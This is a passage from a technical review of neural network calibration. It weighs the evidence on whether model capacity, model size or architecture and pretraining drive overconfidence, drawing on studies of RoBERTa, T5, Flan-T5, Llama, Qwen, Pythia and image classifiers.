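$$\ell(s) = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-s\,(z_y - z_k)}\Bigr)$$

For a correctly classified example, $z_y$ is larger than every other logit, so the loss shrinks towards zero as $s$ grows. For a misclassified example, at least one other logit is larger than $z_y$, so the loss grows without limit.

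Doubling the earlier example's logits of 3, 1 and 0 lowers the loss from 0.170 to 0.021 if the first class is the true one, but raises it from 2.17 to 4.02 if the second class is. The increase is about twelve times the decrease. If every example were like one of these two cases, doubling would lower the average loss only when more than 92.5% of the answers were right. A network that is right on nearly all its training images would therefore lower its training loss by doubling its logits. On a test set where it is right 73% of the time, the same change would raise the average loss by 0.39 without changing the accuracy.

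Capacity affects overconfidence because training errors limit how large the logits become. When a small network still misclassifies some training examples, increasing its logits greatly increases the loss on those examples, so the training loss rises once the logit scale $s$ passes an optimal value. A network large enough to fit every example, including the ambiguous and mislabelled ones, has no such limit. Weight decay also limits the logits, since large logits generally need large weights, and this is consistent with its effect on calibration in the 2017 experiments.

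If overconfidence comes mainly from logits that are too large, temperature scaling should correct most of it, as it did for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. Guo and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which fitted nearly equal multipliers for the different classes. This is good evidence that the logits were too large overall, but weaker evidence that capacity was the cause, because anything else that inflated the logits would produce the same result.

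### RoBERTa and T5 during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually minimises the same loss, so the argument should also apply to pretrained models. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* by recording accuracy, confidence and ECE at intervals while fine-tuning RoBERTa-base and T5-base. They used MNLI, Yahoo Answers, AG News (news topics) and SST-2 (positive or negative sentences from film reviews). The longest runs lasted 225,000 steps (weight updates).

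Chen and colleagues found that models passed through two states. In the under-fitted state, accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE goes up when confidence rises faster and down when accuracy does. In the over-fitted state, accuracy has levelled off but confidence keeps rising, so ECE rises steadily. The name "over-fitted" is a little misleading, because accuracy does not fall. The researchers argue that models progress through these same states with longer training, more training examples, more trainable parameters or a larger model size.

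Their tests of trainable parameters are the cleanest evidence about capacity because the pretrained model stays the same. In one series, they froze T5 or RoBERTa and trained only adapters, small modules inserted between its layers, with widths from 1 to 1,024. Wider adapters barely changed accuracy but raised confidence and ECE. In another series, they trained only a soft prompt, 1 to 50 adjustable vectors placed before the input. Longer prompts raised accuracy and confidence at nearly the same rate, and ECE fell. More capacity raised confidence in both series but harmed calibration only where accuracy had little room to improve.

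Increasing the training-set size can also either improve or worsen calibration. Chen and colleagues varied it from zero to 1,024 examples per class, and up to 8,192 on MNLI. RoBERTa's confidence rose with the number of examples, while T5's fell at first. ECE fluctuated, and its sharp changes depended on whether accuracy or confidence was growing faster.

More training data can also improve calibration considerably. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on two training sets from Winogrande, a test of what a pronoun or blank in a sentence refers to. With 580 training examples, accuracy was 78.0% and ECE was 20.5 points. With 2,258, accuracy was 84.5% and ECE was 14.8. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B improved by about 4 and 6 points, while Llama2-13B hardly changed. These results are compatible with the argument about capacity, because a larger training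 set is harder to fit completely and teaches the model more.

Model size had mixed effects on calibration. Chen and colleagues compared four sizes of T5, from small to 3 billion parameters, and six of RoBERTa, from tiny to large. T5's ECE fell with size on SST-2 and MNLI, where the larger models were substantially more accurate. On Yahoo Answers, accuracy levelled off and ECE rose with size for both families.

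The MNLI result appears to differ from the one in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, where T5-large had the higher error. The two do not necessarily conflict, since a trend over four sizes can include a step in the other direction, but they show how much one model can vary between runs. On MNLI, Chen and colleagues' T5-base had 86.5% accuracy and 94.9% average confidence, a signed gap of 8.4 points. The later study's T5-base, which used the same recipe, had a signed gap of 6.4 points. This 2-point difference is nearly twice the 1.1 points between the later study's T5-base and T5-large.

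### Confidence on wrong answers

ECE mixes right and wrong answers, so Chen and colleagues also averaged the confidence on each separately. These are their figures for ordinary fine-tuning, in percent:

| Dataset | T5-base, right answers | T5-base, wrong answers | RoBERTa-base, right answers | RoBERTa-base, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 96.5 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 87.4 |
| Amazon Fine Foods | 97.0 | 82.1 | 98.9 | 90.8 |
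| DynaSent | 90.1 | 75.1 | 96.4 | 88.1 |

RoBERTa-base is only about 8 to 10 points less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Confidence in wrong answers rose throughout fine-tuning and was higher in larger models. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn to become calibrated in training, even where ECE falls.

That conclusion relies too much on models' confidence in their wrong answers. A calibrated model that assigns 86.5% confidence to every answer is 86.5% confident in its wrong ones, which is higher than T5-base's 84.1% confidence in its wrong answers on MNLI. If such a model became more accurate and stayed calibrated, its confidence in its wrong answers would rise.

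Inputs with no right answer avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models 1,000 texts, each made of twenty random words. After fine-tuning on SST-2, RoBERTa classified these texts as positive or negative with an average confidence of 96.3%, and T5 with 84.5%. After fine-tuning on the ten topics of Yahoo Answers, RoBERTa averaged 78.5% and T5 57.0%. The confidence the models gained on film reviews spread to text that gave no grounds for it.

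Overconfidence also spreads between languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) compared pretrained-only models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions in many languages. Instruction tuning increased overconfidence in every language, even those unlikely to appear in the tuning data. A general increase in the scale of the logits would have this effect, but the comparison does not show that it is the cause.

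### Where calibration is best during training

If long training causes overconfidence, an earlier checkpoint of a model should be better calibrated than a later one. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found this in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the vision transformer ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, and Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge science questions. In all three, ECE on held-out data reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only marginally.

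The earliest copy is not the best one, however. Of the three ResNet-50 checkpoints that Xie and colleagues examined closely, the one at epoch 40 had the lowest accuracy and the highest ECE. ECE was lowest at epoch 60 and had risen again by epoch 200. (The minimum of a fluctuating curve always looks a little better than it is, but that would not produce the long rise afterwards.)

Xie and colleagues also sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how confident the network was at epoch 60. Ordinary training gradually raised the network's confidence on the uncertain images until it nearly matched its confidence on the others. Unlike a uniform increase, this erases information about which images are hard. Adding penalties that kept the network close to its own earlier predictions limited this rise.

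*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) gives a related warning about language models. It measures how well confidence separates good answers from bad ones, using the prediction rejection ratio, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Over ten epochs of fine-tuning, this score fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. This is a large drop, and many researchers choose how long to fine-tune based on accuracy alone.

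### Questions the model could already answer

A network trained from scratch must learn its training examples before it can become overconfident about them. A pretrained model may already answer many of them correctly when fine-tuning begins. The loss on those examples is −log(confidence) from the first step, so training can lower it only by raising confidence.

Wang and colleagues tested this on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They sampled Llama3-8B's answers repeatedly to sort the training questions into known and unknown, then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, and even a one-fifth share was enough to worsen it. Accuracy and confidence rose together when the model trained only on unknown questions, but when it trained only on known ones, accuracy levelled off after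 about 200 steps while confidence kept rising.

Training on known questions also narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. On unfamiliar test data, the model's average confidence was above 85% for both. Its AUROC on that data was 0.77 after 600 steps, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions. The same ECE pattern appeared with Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on other datasets, and when the researchers trained all of Llama3-8B's weights instead of a small added set.

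Known questions are usually easier than unknown ones, so the six training sets differed in difficulty as well as familiarity. This hardly matters for the argument about the loss, which depends on whether the model already gets the example right, but it does matter for any practical advice drawn from the results. Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

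Wang and colleagues got better results with a more targeted change, which discouraged high confidence only on questions whose loss was already low during training. With one version of this method, Llama3-8B's ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 11.2 to 2.5 points, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 84.8% to 85.6%. Discouraging high confidence on all questions, or on a random selection, reduced accuracy. Of all the evidence for the view, this comes closest to showing a cause, because the researchers intervened on the examples that are supposed to cause overconfidence.

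It also suggests another way model size could matter. A larger model has usually learned more before fine-tuning, so more of any fine-tuning set will overlap with what it has already learned. However, Wang and colleagues did not compare sizes within a model family, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters.

### Flan-T5 on familiar and new datasets

*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared the large (783 million parameters) and XL (2.85 billion) sizes of Flan-T5, a version of T5 already trained on many tasks with written instructions. Without further tuning, XL had the higher ECE on SST-2 and its five-level counterpart, SST-5, both of which Flan-T5 had probably seen in training. XL had the lower ECE on two new datasets, Hate Speech and Manifestos, the second of which sorts sentences from party programmes by topic.

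One would expect this if the larger model had fitted the familiar datasets more closely, but the evidence is limited because SST-5 is the only familiar dataset with usable figures. The calibration errors printed for Flan-T5-large on SST-2 cannot be ordinary ECE, because they are incompatible with the model's high accuracy and low log loss.

The results of fine-tuning Flan-T5-large are more solid, and they repeat the 2017 pattern. Li and colleagues trained the model on 50 sentences from SST-5. Its F1 score, averaged over the five classes, rose from 42.0 to 46.3, although its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 50.6%. Its log loss on the test set rose from 1.18 to 3.20, and its ECE rose from 14.2 to 40.3 points. They used early stopping, which ends training when a score on held-out data stops improving. But the score they monitored on SST-5 was F1, which depends only on the model's answers, so growing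 confidence could not trigger the stop.

On Manifestos, fine-tuning had the opposite effect. Training the model on 800 examples raised its accuracy on the sentences from 21% to 38% and lowered ECE from 43.2 to 20.1 points. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the model was still under-fitted and had much accuracy to gain.

Fine-tuning lowered Flan-T5-XL's ECE on every dataset tested, including SST-5, which is evidence against the simplest version of the view. But the difference between XL and the large version may reflect tuning method as well as size. Li and colleagues tuned XL with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, and they appear to have trained all the weights of the large version. XL may therefore have had less freedom to fit the 50 examples. The adapter experiments suggest that this would reduce overconfidence, but these results don't show how much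 of the difference is due to LoRA and how much to size.

### How far this explains T5-large and RoBERTa-large

T5-large roughly fits this view. On Yahoo Answers, it is more confident than T5-base but hardly more accurate, which closely matches the pattern expected from overfitting. Its lower AUROC also fits, since Xie and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that continued training on examples a model already gets right makes certain and uncertain cases harder to distinguish.

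RoBERTa-large, with its mostly lower ECE, seems to contradict the view. Part of the answer is that RoBERTa's confidence had little room left to rise. To allow for this, one can compare the errors that a model's confidence implies with the errors it makes. An average confidence of 95% implies five errors in a hundred, and if the model makes ten, its confidence accounts for half of them. The figures in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* give these shares:

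| Dataset | T5-base | T5-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fine Foods | 49% | 32% | 22% | 21% |
| DynaSent | 62% | 46% | 22% | 21% |
| MNLI | 45% | 24% | 24% | 26% |
| Yahoo Answers | 73% | 63% | 29% | 28% |

A calibrated model's confidence would account for 100% of its errors. For T5, this share falls by 10 to 21 percentage points from the base-size model to the large one. For RoBERTa, it hardly changes, staying between 20% and 30% at both sizes. By this measure, RoBERTa-large is no better calibrated than RoBERTa-base. Its ECE is lower on three datasets because it makes fewer errors and underestimates them by about the same factor.

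The view can explain why RoBERTa-large looks better calibrated without having become less confident. It has more trouble explaining the difference between the RoBERTa and T5 families. RoBERTa-base has about a sixth as many parameters as T5-large, yet its ECE is higher on all four datasets. If capacity means parameter count, this is the opposite of what the view implies.

A defender of the view could answer that overconfidence depends on how closely fine-tuning fits the training set, and that RoBERTa reaches a close fit faster. Chen and colleagues' results give this some support. They found that RoBERTa was much more accurate than T5 after only one, two or four examples per class, and that its confidence rose from the start. But this answer changes the claim, because it makes capacity one of several things that determine how closely a model fits its training data, along with the pretraining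 method, the number of steps and the learning rate. Comparing the models' training losses at the end of fine-tuning would test the answer directly. If RoBERTa-base does not have a lower training loss than T5-large, the answer is wrong.

### Underconfident image classifiers

The view also has to account for accurate networks that are underconfident, like the seven torchvision classifiers in the previous section. These networks are compatible with the argument about the loss, which applies only when the loss keeps falling as the probability of the true class rises. Some training methods remove this property, such as label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the true class with a slightly lower one and spreads the remainder over all classes. With a smoothing of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the loss is lowest when the true class gets a probability of 90.01%. Above that probability, further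 training lowers confidence, however large the network is. Label smoothing alone would not bring a network down to the torchvision ResNet-50's average confidence of 40%, but it shows that neither capacity nor long training produces overconfidence under every loss.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that extra capacity tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, whether the smaller model is underconfident or overconfident. Three pairs of torchvision models differ mainly in size, and in each pair the larger model has the higher signed gap. The gap rises from −6.3 points in ViT-B/32 to −2.8 in ViT-L/32, from −5.5 in ViT-B/16 to −0.8 in ViT-L/16, and from −18.7 to −12.5 between the two ConvNeXts. T5's signed gap also rises with size. This brings confidence closer to accuracy in the image classifiers but worsens calibration in T5, because T5-base was already overconfident.

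The narrower claim has exceptions too. CLIP's largest version is more underconfident than its smaller ones on CIFAR-100, and the ECE of the torchvision ResNets does not consistently rise or fall with depth. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration worsens with model size less in recent architectures than in earlier image networks, where the decline was marked. They concluded that size and the amount of pretraining do not fully explain the differences between models, and that architecture is a major factor.

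## The view that larger language models are better calibrated

The capacity argument applies to a network that has already learned its training set and can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident. Language models are rarely in that position during pretraining, because there is more text than they can learn completely. Several research groups have therefore argued that larger language models should be better calibrated. Their evidence is strongest for multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. The improvement with size is often small when confidence is measured in other ways, and some recent studies find none.

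### T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) compared T5 models of 3 and 11 billion parameters on question answering. It also tested the smaller models BART (0.4 billion), which has an encoder and a decoder like T5, and GPT-2 large (0.7 billion), which only predicts the next token.

An answer such as "cell division" takes several tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens. The researchers rescaled these products to sum to one over the candidates, as one can do with T5's label words:

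$$P_N(\hat{Y}\mid X) = \frac{P(\hat{Y}\mid X)}{\sum_{Y'} P(Y'\mid X)}$$

Here $X$ is the question, $\hat{Y}$ is the most likely candidate, and the sum runs over all candidates $Y'$. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001, the confidence in the first is 60%, even though the model assigned 99% of its probability to other text. In multiple-choice questions, the candidates are the answer options. For questions whose answer is an excerpt from a passage, the researchers picked five likely excerpts as candidates.

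Without training in answering questions, both T5 models answered only about a third of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so the main comparison uses UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets. BART and GPT-2 had the same kind of fine-tuning. The mixed questions below come from several datasets on science, reading comprehension and social situations. MMLU is a harder set of exam questions from many subjects. All results are in percent or percentage points.

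| Model after fine-tuning | Parameters | Accuracy, mixed questions | ECE, mixed questions | Accuracy, MMLU | ECE, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.4 billion | 66.2 | 16.6 | – | – |
| GPT-2 large | 0.7 billion | 41.4 | 24.3 | – | – |
| T5 | 3 billion | 76.9 | 9.5 | 43.7 | 22.2 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 81.6 | 6.7 | 47.9 | 17.5 |

The larger T5 has the lower calibration error on both sets. GPT-2 large has more parameters than BART but a higher error, so parameter count alone does not predict calibration across architectures.

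These figures are not comparable with the T5 results in earlier sections, because Jiang and colleagues computed ECE over all candidates instead of only the top answer. Suppose a model always puts 100% on one of four options and is right half the time. Its ECE is 50 points for the top answer but 25 points over all four options, because three quarters of the candidates have a confidence of 0% and one in six of those is correct, a gap of only about 17 points.

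The larger T5 loses part of its advantage after correction. The researchers trained both models further with a loss that widens the margin between the correct candidate and the others, then applied temperature scaling. On the mixed questions, the 11-billion model still had the lower ECE, 3.6 points against 4.9. On MMLU, its ECE was now higher, 9.8 against 7.5, because scaling nearly halved the smaller model's error but barely changed the larger model's. The temperatures came from other datasets, so the reversal may be partly due to how well each temperature happened to transfer.

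Jiang and colleagues noted that their result on model size contradicts what Guo and colleagues found for image classifiers, and they suggested that the training data explains the difference. The size of CIFAR-100 limits what a ResNet can learn from it, but pretraining text does not limit a language model in this way, so a larger model can use its extra capacity to model the distribution of text and memorise facts.

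This explanation covers only pretraining. UnifiedQA was also fine-tuned on a limited set of questions, where extra capacity should again raise confidence, as it may have done in T5-large. Both views could be right if a larger model starts fine-tuning better calibrated and loses some of that advantage during it.

### Next-token probabilities

If the explanation is correct, the effect of size should appear in next-token prediction, the task that pretraining teaches. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured this in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, using pretrained-only models and web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce overlap with the training text. Pythia is a series of open research models, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are two generations of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

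| Family | Sizes | Lowest and highest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 0.4 and 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.6 and 1.3 |
| Qwen3 (without mixture-of-experts models) | 0.6 to 14 billion | 0.6 and 0.9 |

ECE fell by 0.76 points from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, and 0.69 points of that drop came between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The change from 14 to 72 billion was too small to distinguish from zero.

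The larger Pythia models are not clearly better calibrated than the smaller ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a correction to the probability of each model's top token and measured how much it lowered the loss on other texts. Among the ten Pythia models, it helped the largest most, but lowered its loss by only 0.04%. More flexible corrections, which adjust the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, generally helped the small models more, but never lowered any model's loss by more than 0.34%.

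Training on plenty of text seems to keep next-token confidence close to accuracy even in a model with 14 million parameters, so larger models have little room to improve on this measure. The differences of several points in question answering probably arise in the step from predicting text to choosing a correct answer.

### Lettered answers and "none of the above"

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested four pretrained-only models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models had the same kind of architecture and were each trained on 850 billion tokens, so comparing them tests the effect of size more cleanly than comparing models from different developers.

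The prompt lists the possible answers as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the probability of each letter is the model's confidence in that option. Scoring the text of an answer instead can be misleading, because the model divides its probability between different wordings of a correct answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the correct option "devoted" had a probability of 4%, while "dedicated", which was not among the options, had 94%. When the model sees the options and answers with a letter, their wording and length no longer matter.

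With this format, ECE fell with model size in almost all cases. The largest models' calibration curves (reliability diagrams with the same number of predictions in every bin) lay close to the diagonal, even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for the models, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Adding five solved examples to the prompt improved calibration further.

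Many of the questions came from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks built by many researchers. As Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge, an analysis by the BIG-bench collaboration (2022) had found that calibration improves with size across a wide range of models. Anthropic's curves show the same trend with different models and the lettered format. However, accuracy and calibration error were not noticeably correlated across the individual BIG-bench tasks.

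The researchers replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", which is the correct answer whenever the option it replaced was correct. On MMLU, this sharply reduced accuracy and made calibration for that option much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and giving it five or twenty solved examples did not fix this.

On ordinary multiple-choice questions, a model only has to pick the best option. When "none of the above" is included, it also has to determine whether any of the other options is right. Good calibration on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show that a model can estimate how likely a single answer is to be true.

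Kadavath and colleagues tested that ability more directly by showing a model one proposed answer and asking whether it was true or false. When the answers came from existing test questions, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident. When the model judged answers it had written itself, its probabilities were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Including solved examples in the prompt improved these probabilities considerably.

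The researchers also trained each model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia questions, the larger models were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, and the smallest had the highest error. On arithmetic, text completion and programming, calibration was often poor, mostly because the predictions were too low.

On programming problems, models' Brier scores for judging their own answers did not improve with size. But small models' programs were almost always wrong, so a small model could get a low (good) Brier score just by rating every program as likely wrong.

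### Eighty models on MMLU-Pro

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 newer models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. It prompted the models to reason briefly before answering.

They read confidence in three ways. One was a number that the model stated. Another came from hedging words such as "probably", which a separate language model converted into a score. The third was token probability, averaged over the whole response:

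$$\text{confidence} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. This differs from the probability of an answer letter that Kadavath and colleagues used. In a response of 100 tokens, if 99 have a probability of 0.98 and the answer letter has 0.40, the confidence is still 0.97. A result with this measure therefore says as much about the wording of the reasoning as about the answer.

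Larger models tended to have lower ECE and higher AUROC, most clearly when confidence was measured by token probability or stated as a number. But the 80 models differ in much more than size. GPT-4.1, for example, was accurate but poorly calibrated, while the less accurate Qwen3-235B-A22B had more reliable confidence.

The Qwen3 series, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, gives a better comparison because its models had similar training. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models consistently had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the small ones. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion models often separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. The gains levelled off at larger sizes, and the 8-billion model was already competitive with the larger ones.

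This trend partly reversed when measured by AUROC with confidence taken from hedging words. Small models often ignored the instructions or expressed no uncertainty, and the judging model tended to score such responses as very uncertain. Many of these responses were also wrong, so the scores separated right answers from wrong ones well. Tao, Dong and colleagues point out that this is a side effect of failing to follow instructions and does not mean small models estimate their uncertainty better.

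Formatting may affect the other comparisons too. The researchers excluded responses from which they could not extract a confidence score. If small models produced more of these, their remaining responses are a more selective sample than those of large models.

A falling ECE can also come from rising accuracy alone. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size. Larger models had lower ECE because their accuracy rose towards that level. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) held accuracy equal across three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and found that Brier scores got worse with size.

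### Entropy calibration and its power law

All the measurements so far concern single tokens or answers that are right or wrong. A story has no correct answer, so ECE cannot show whether a model is calibrated when it writes one. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, used a different definition for longer text. A model is entropy calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{Y}\sim\hat{p}}\bigl[-\log \hat{p}(\hat{Y})\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p^*}\bigl[-\log \hat{p}(Y)\bigr]$$

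where $\hat{p}$ is the model's distribution over texts and $p^*$ the distribution of human text. The left side is the model's entropy, the average surprise (minus the log probability) of text that it generates itself. The right side is its log loss, the average surprise of text that people wrote. If entropy is higher, the model is underconfident and its text tends to become incoherent. If entropy is lower, the model is overconfident and its text tends to be repetitive.

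The researchers measured both quantities in pretrained-only models with roughly 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Entropy was too high, and the gap grew as the generated text got longer. A model is trained to predict the next token of human text, but during generation it continues its own text, so an odd word can make further errors more likely.

This explains how Pythia and Qwen2.5 can be nearly calibrated on the next token of a web page but badly calibrated across a thousand tokens of text they generate.

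Cao and colleagues found that the error follows a power law in model size $N$:

$$\text{error} \propto N^{b}$$

On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope $b$. A model ten times larger has $10^{b}$ times the error, so $b = 0$ means no improvement and $b = -1$ means a tenfold reduction.

The fitted exponent was about −0.05 for Wikipedia passages (WikiText-103) and stories (WritingPrompts), so a model ten times larger has about 11% less error ($10^{-0.05} = 0.89$). Halving the error would take a model about a million times larger. For solutions to programming problems (CodeContests), the exponent was about −0.3, so a model ten times larger has about half the error.

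A simplified model suggests why code improves faster. Suppose that the $i$-th most common token has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, and that generation goes wrong whenever the model produces a token it saw only once in training. For a training set of $m$ tokens, the expected probability of producing such a token is

$$C_{\alpha}\, m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

where $C_\alpha$ is a constant. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, as in ordinary text, the exponent is close to 0. More training data teaches the model many rare tokens, but it also brings new ones that appear only once. Code has a larger $\alpha$ and fewer rare tokens, so the risk falls faster. The next table compares the predictions with the fitted exponents for older models (Llama 2 and Pythia) and newer ones (Llama 3 and Qwen2.5).

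| Dataset | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Fitted, older models | Fitted, newer models | Error removed by a tenfold larger model, older to newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 0.918 | +0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 | 0% to 26% |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 | 0% to 26% |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 | 37% to 55% |

The prediction for WikiText-103 should not be taken literally. The formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, whose probabilities cannot sum to 1 when $\alpha \le 1$.

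The simplified model also describes growth in training data, while the fitted exponents describe growth in parameters. The two match only if data grows in proportion to model size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that Pythia models of every size were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. This mismatch weakens the explanation but not the measured exponents, which show little benefit from size in ordinary text. Cao and colleagues suspect that newer models improve faster because their pretraining data changed, but the developers of three of the four families have not published the details.

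### Studies that find a weak effect or none

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of estimating the confidence of 11 models on factual questions with short answers. The models' known sizes range from 7 to 123 billion parameters. The methods include token probabilities, stated confidence and small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input.

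Besides the usual measures, the researchers tested three properties of the confidence scores. A score should stay the same when the instructions are reworded, stay the same when the answer is reworded without changing its meaning, and change when the answer's meaning changes. ECE can be low even when a score fails the third test. In a simulation, a score that depended only on the difficulty of the question, and not on the answer, had an ECE of 1 point and an AUROC of 0.83.

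Larger models did slightly better on the three new properties, but the trend often varied with the model family and the method. ECE, Brier score and AUROC also improved less with size than earlier studies had suggested. Xia and colleagues think this is because earlier studies often looked at only one or two kinds of confidence, such as token probability.

The range of sizes may be another reason. Their smallest model has 7 billion parameters, close to the size at which the gains in Qwen3 began to level off. The two studies are therefore compatible, and both suggest that going from 10 to 100 billion parameters improves calibration much less than going from 1 to 10 billion.

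The choice of method made a much larger difference. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the average ECE was 61 points for stated confidence and 8 points for a classifier trained to predict from the question whether the model knows the answer.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports no trend with size in the calibration of sampled answers from pretrained-only models. It contrasts this with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that calibration on lettered answers improves with size.

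In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) studied the models' activations instead of their output. For each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the layer's activations whether the model's answer will be correct. They used 16 datasets covering facts, science, mathematics and code. The probe's accuracy shows how much usable information about correctness the activations contain, so it is closer to AUROC than to ECE.

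Model size made almost no difference to the accuracy of the best probes. Averaged over the 16 datasets, they were right 67.4% of the time for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 68.0% for the 3-billion model and 68.7% for the 8-billion model. The 8-billion model beat the 1-billion model on only six datasets. Results on individual datasets sometimes varied widely. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, for example, accuracy was 44%, 69% and 58% in order of model size. These swings look more like noise than an effect of size.

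Probe accuracy is also an imperfect way to compare model sizes. If a small model gets 80% of the questions wrong, a probe that always predicts "wrong" is right 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues use 50% as the baseline for guessing, which is fair only if right and wrong answers are equally common.

Between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the confidence that Qwen3 models expressed became much more reliable, while the information available inside the Llama models hardly changed. If the Llama result holds, small models may already contain signals about which answers are likely to be wrong, and the gains in Qwen3 may come from larger models making better use of those signals when they produce a confidence score. Testing this would require taking both measurements on the same models and questions.

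## The view that architecture and pretraining matter more than size

Researchers who hold the capacity or scale view predict calibration from a model's size. Others think the model family is a better predictor. In their view, each family has a typical calibration error, and its models stay close to it whatever their size. T5 and RoBERTa fit this description fairly well, since the difference in calibration error between the two families is about four times the difference between sizes within a family.

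The main evidence for this view is a study of image classifiers by Minderer and colleagues, who concluded that architecture is a major factor in calibration. But model families also differ in pretraining data, training objective and fine-tuning. Comparisons that separate these factors suggest that training methods matter at least as much as architecture, and that size can matter a great deal when the test data differ from the training data.

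### 180 image models from 16 families

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models on ImageNet and 78 related datasets. Nearly all the models had learned the ImageNet classes from labelled examples. CLIP was the exception and classified the images zero-shot from the class names. These are the main families:

| Family | Type of network | Pretraining | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | Labelled images | 87 to 633 |
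| MLP-Mixer | Fully connected layers, without convolution or attention | Labelled images | 60 to 590 |
| BiT | ResNet | Labelled images | 26 to 937 |
| SimCLR | ResNet | Unlabelled images | 26 to 384 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | Social media images with hashtags | 88 to 829 |
| CLIP | ResNet or transformer | Images with captions | 26 to 88 (image encoder) |

Before any correction, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were accurate and well calibrated compared with older networks, but the three overlapped on a plot of ECE against classification error. Temperature scaling removed the differences that came only from general over- or underconfidence, and the families separated. At any given accuracy, ViT then had lower ECE than BiT, and BiT lower than SimCLR.

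Size had a smaller effect than architecture and pretraining. In most families, the larger models had slightly higher ECE but were much more accurate. The largest BiT has 37 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its ECE was only 0.9 points higher, and its classification error was 8 points lower. In a similar pair of ViT models, ECE was 1.0 for the smaller and 1.7 for the larger. By comparison, ECE differed by about 3 points between a ViT-B/32 and a ResNeXt-WSL whose accuracies were within 3 points of each other.

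Larger BiT models have lower classification error and higher ECE, but they stay on BiT's own curve in the plot and never reach ViT's. Minderer and colleagues conclude that size cannot fully explain the difference between the two families. ResNeXt-WSL was an exception to the usual pattern within families, because its larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. The researchers did not investigate why.

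CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy. This is weak evidence about architecture, because CLIP also differs from the other families in its pretraining and its zero-shot use.

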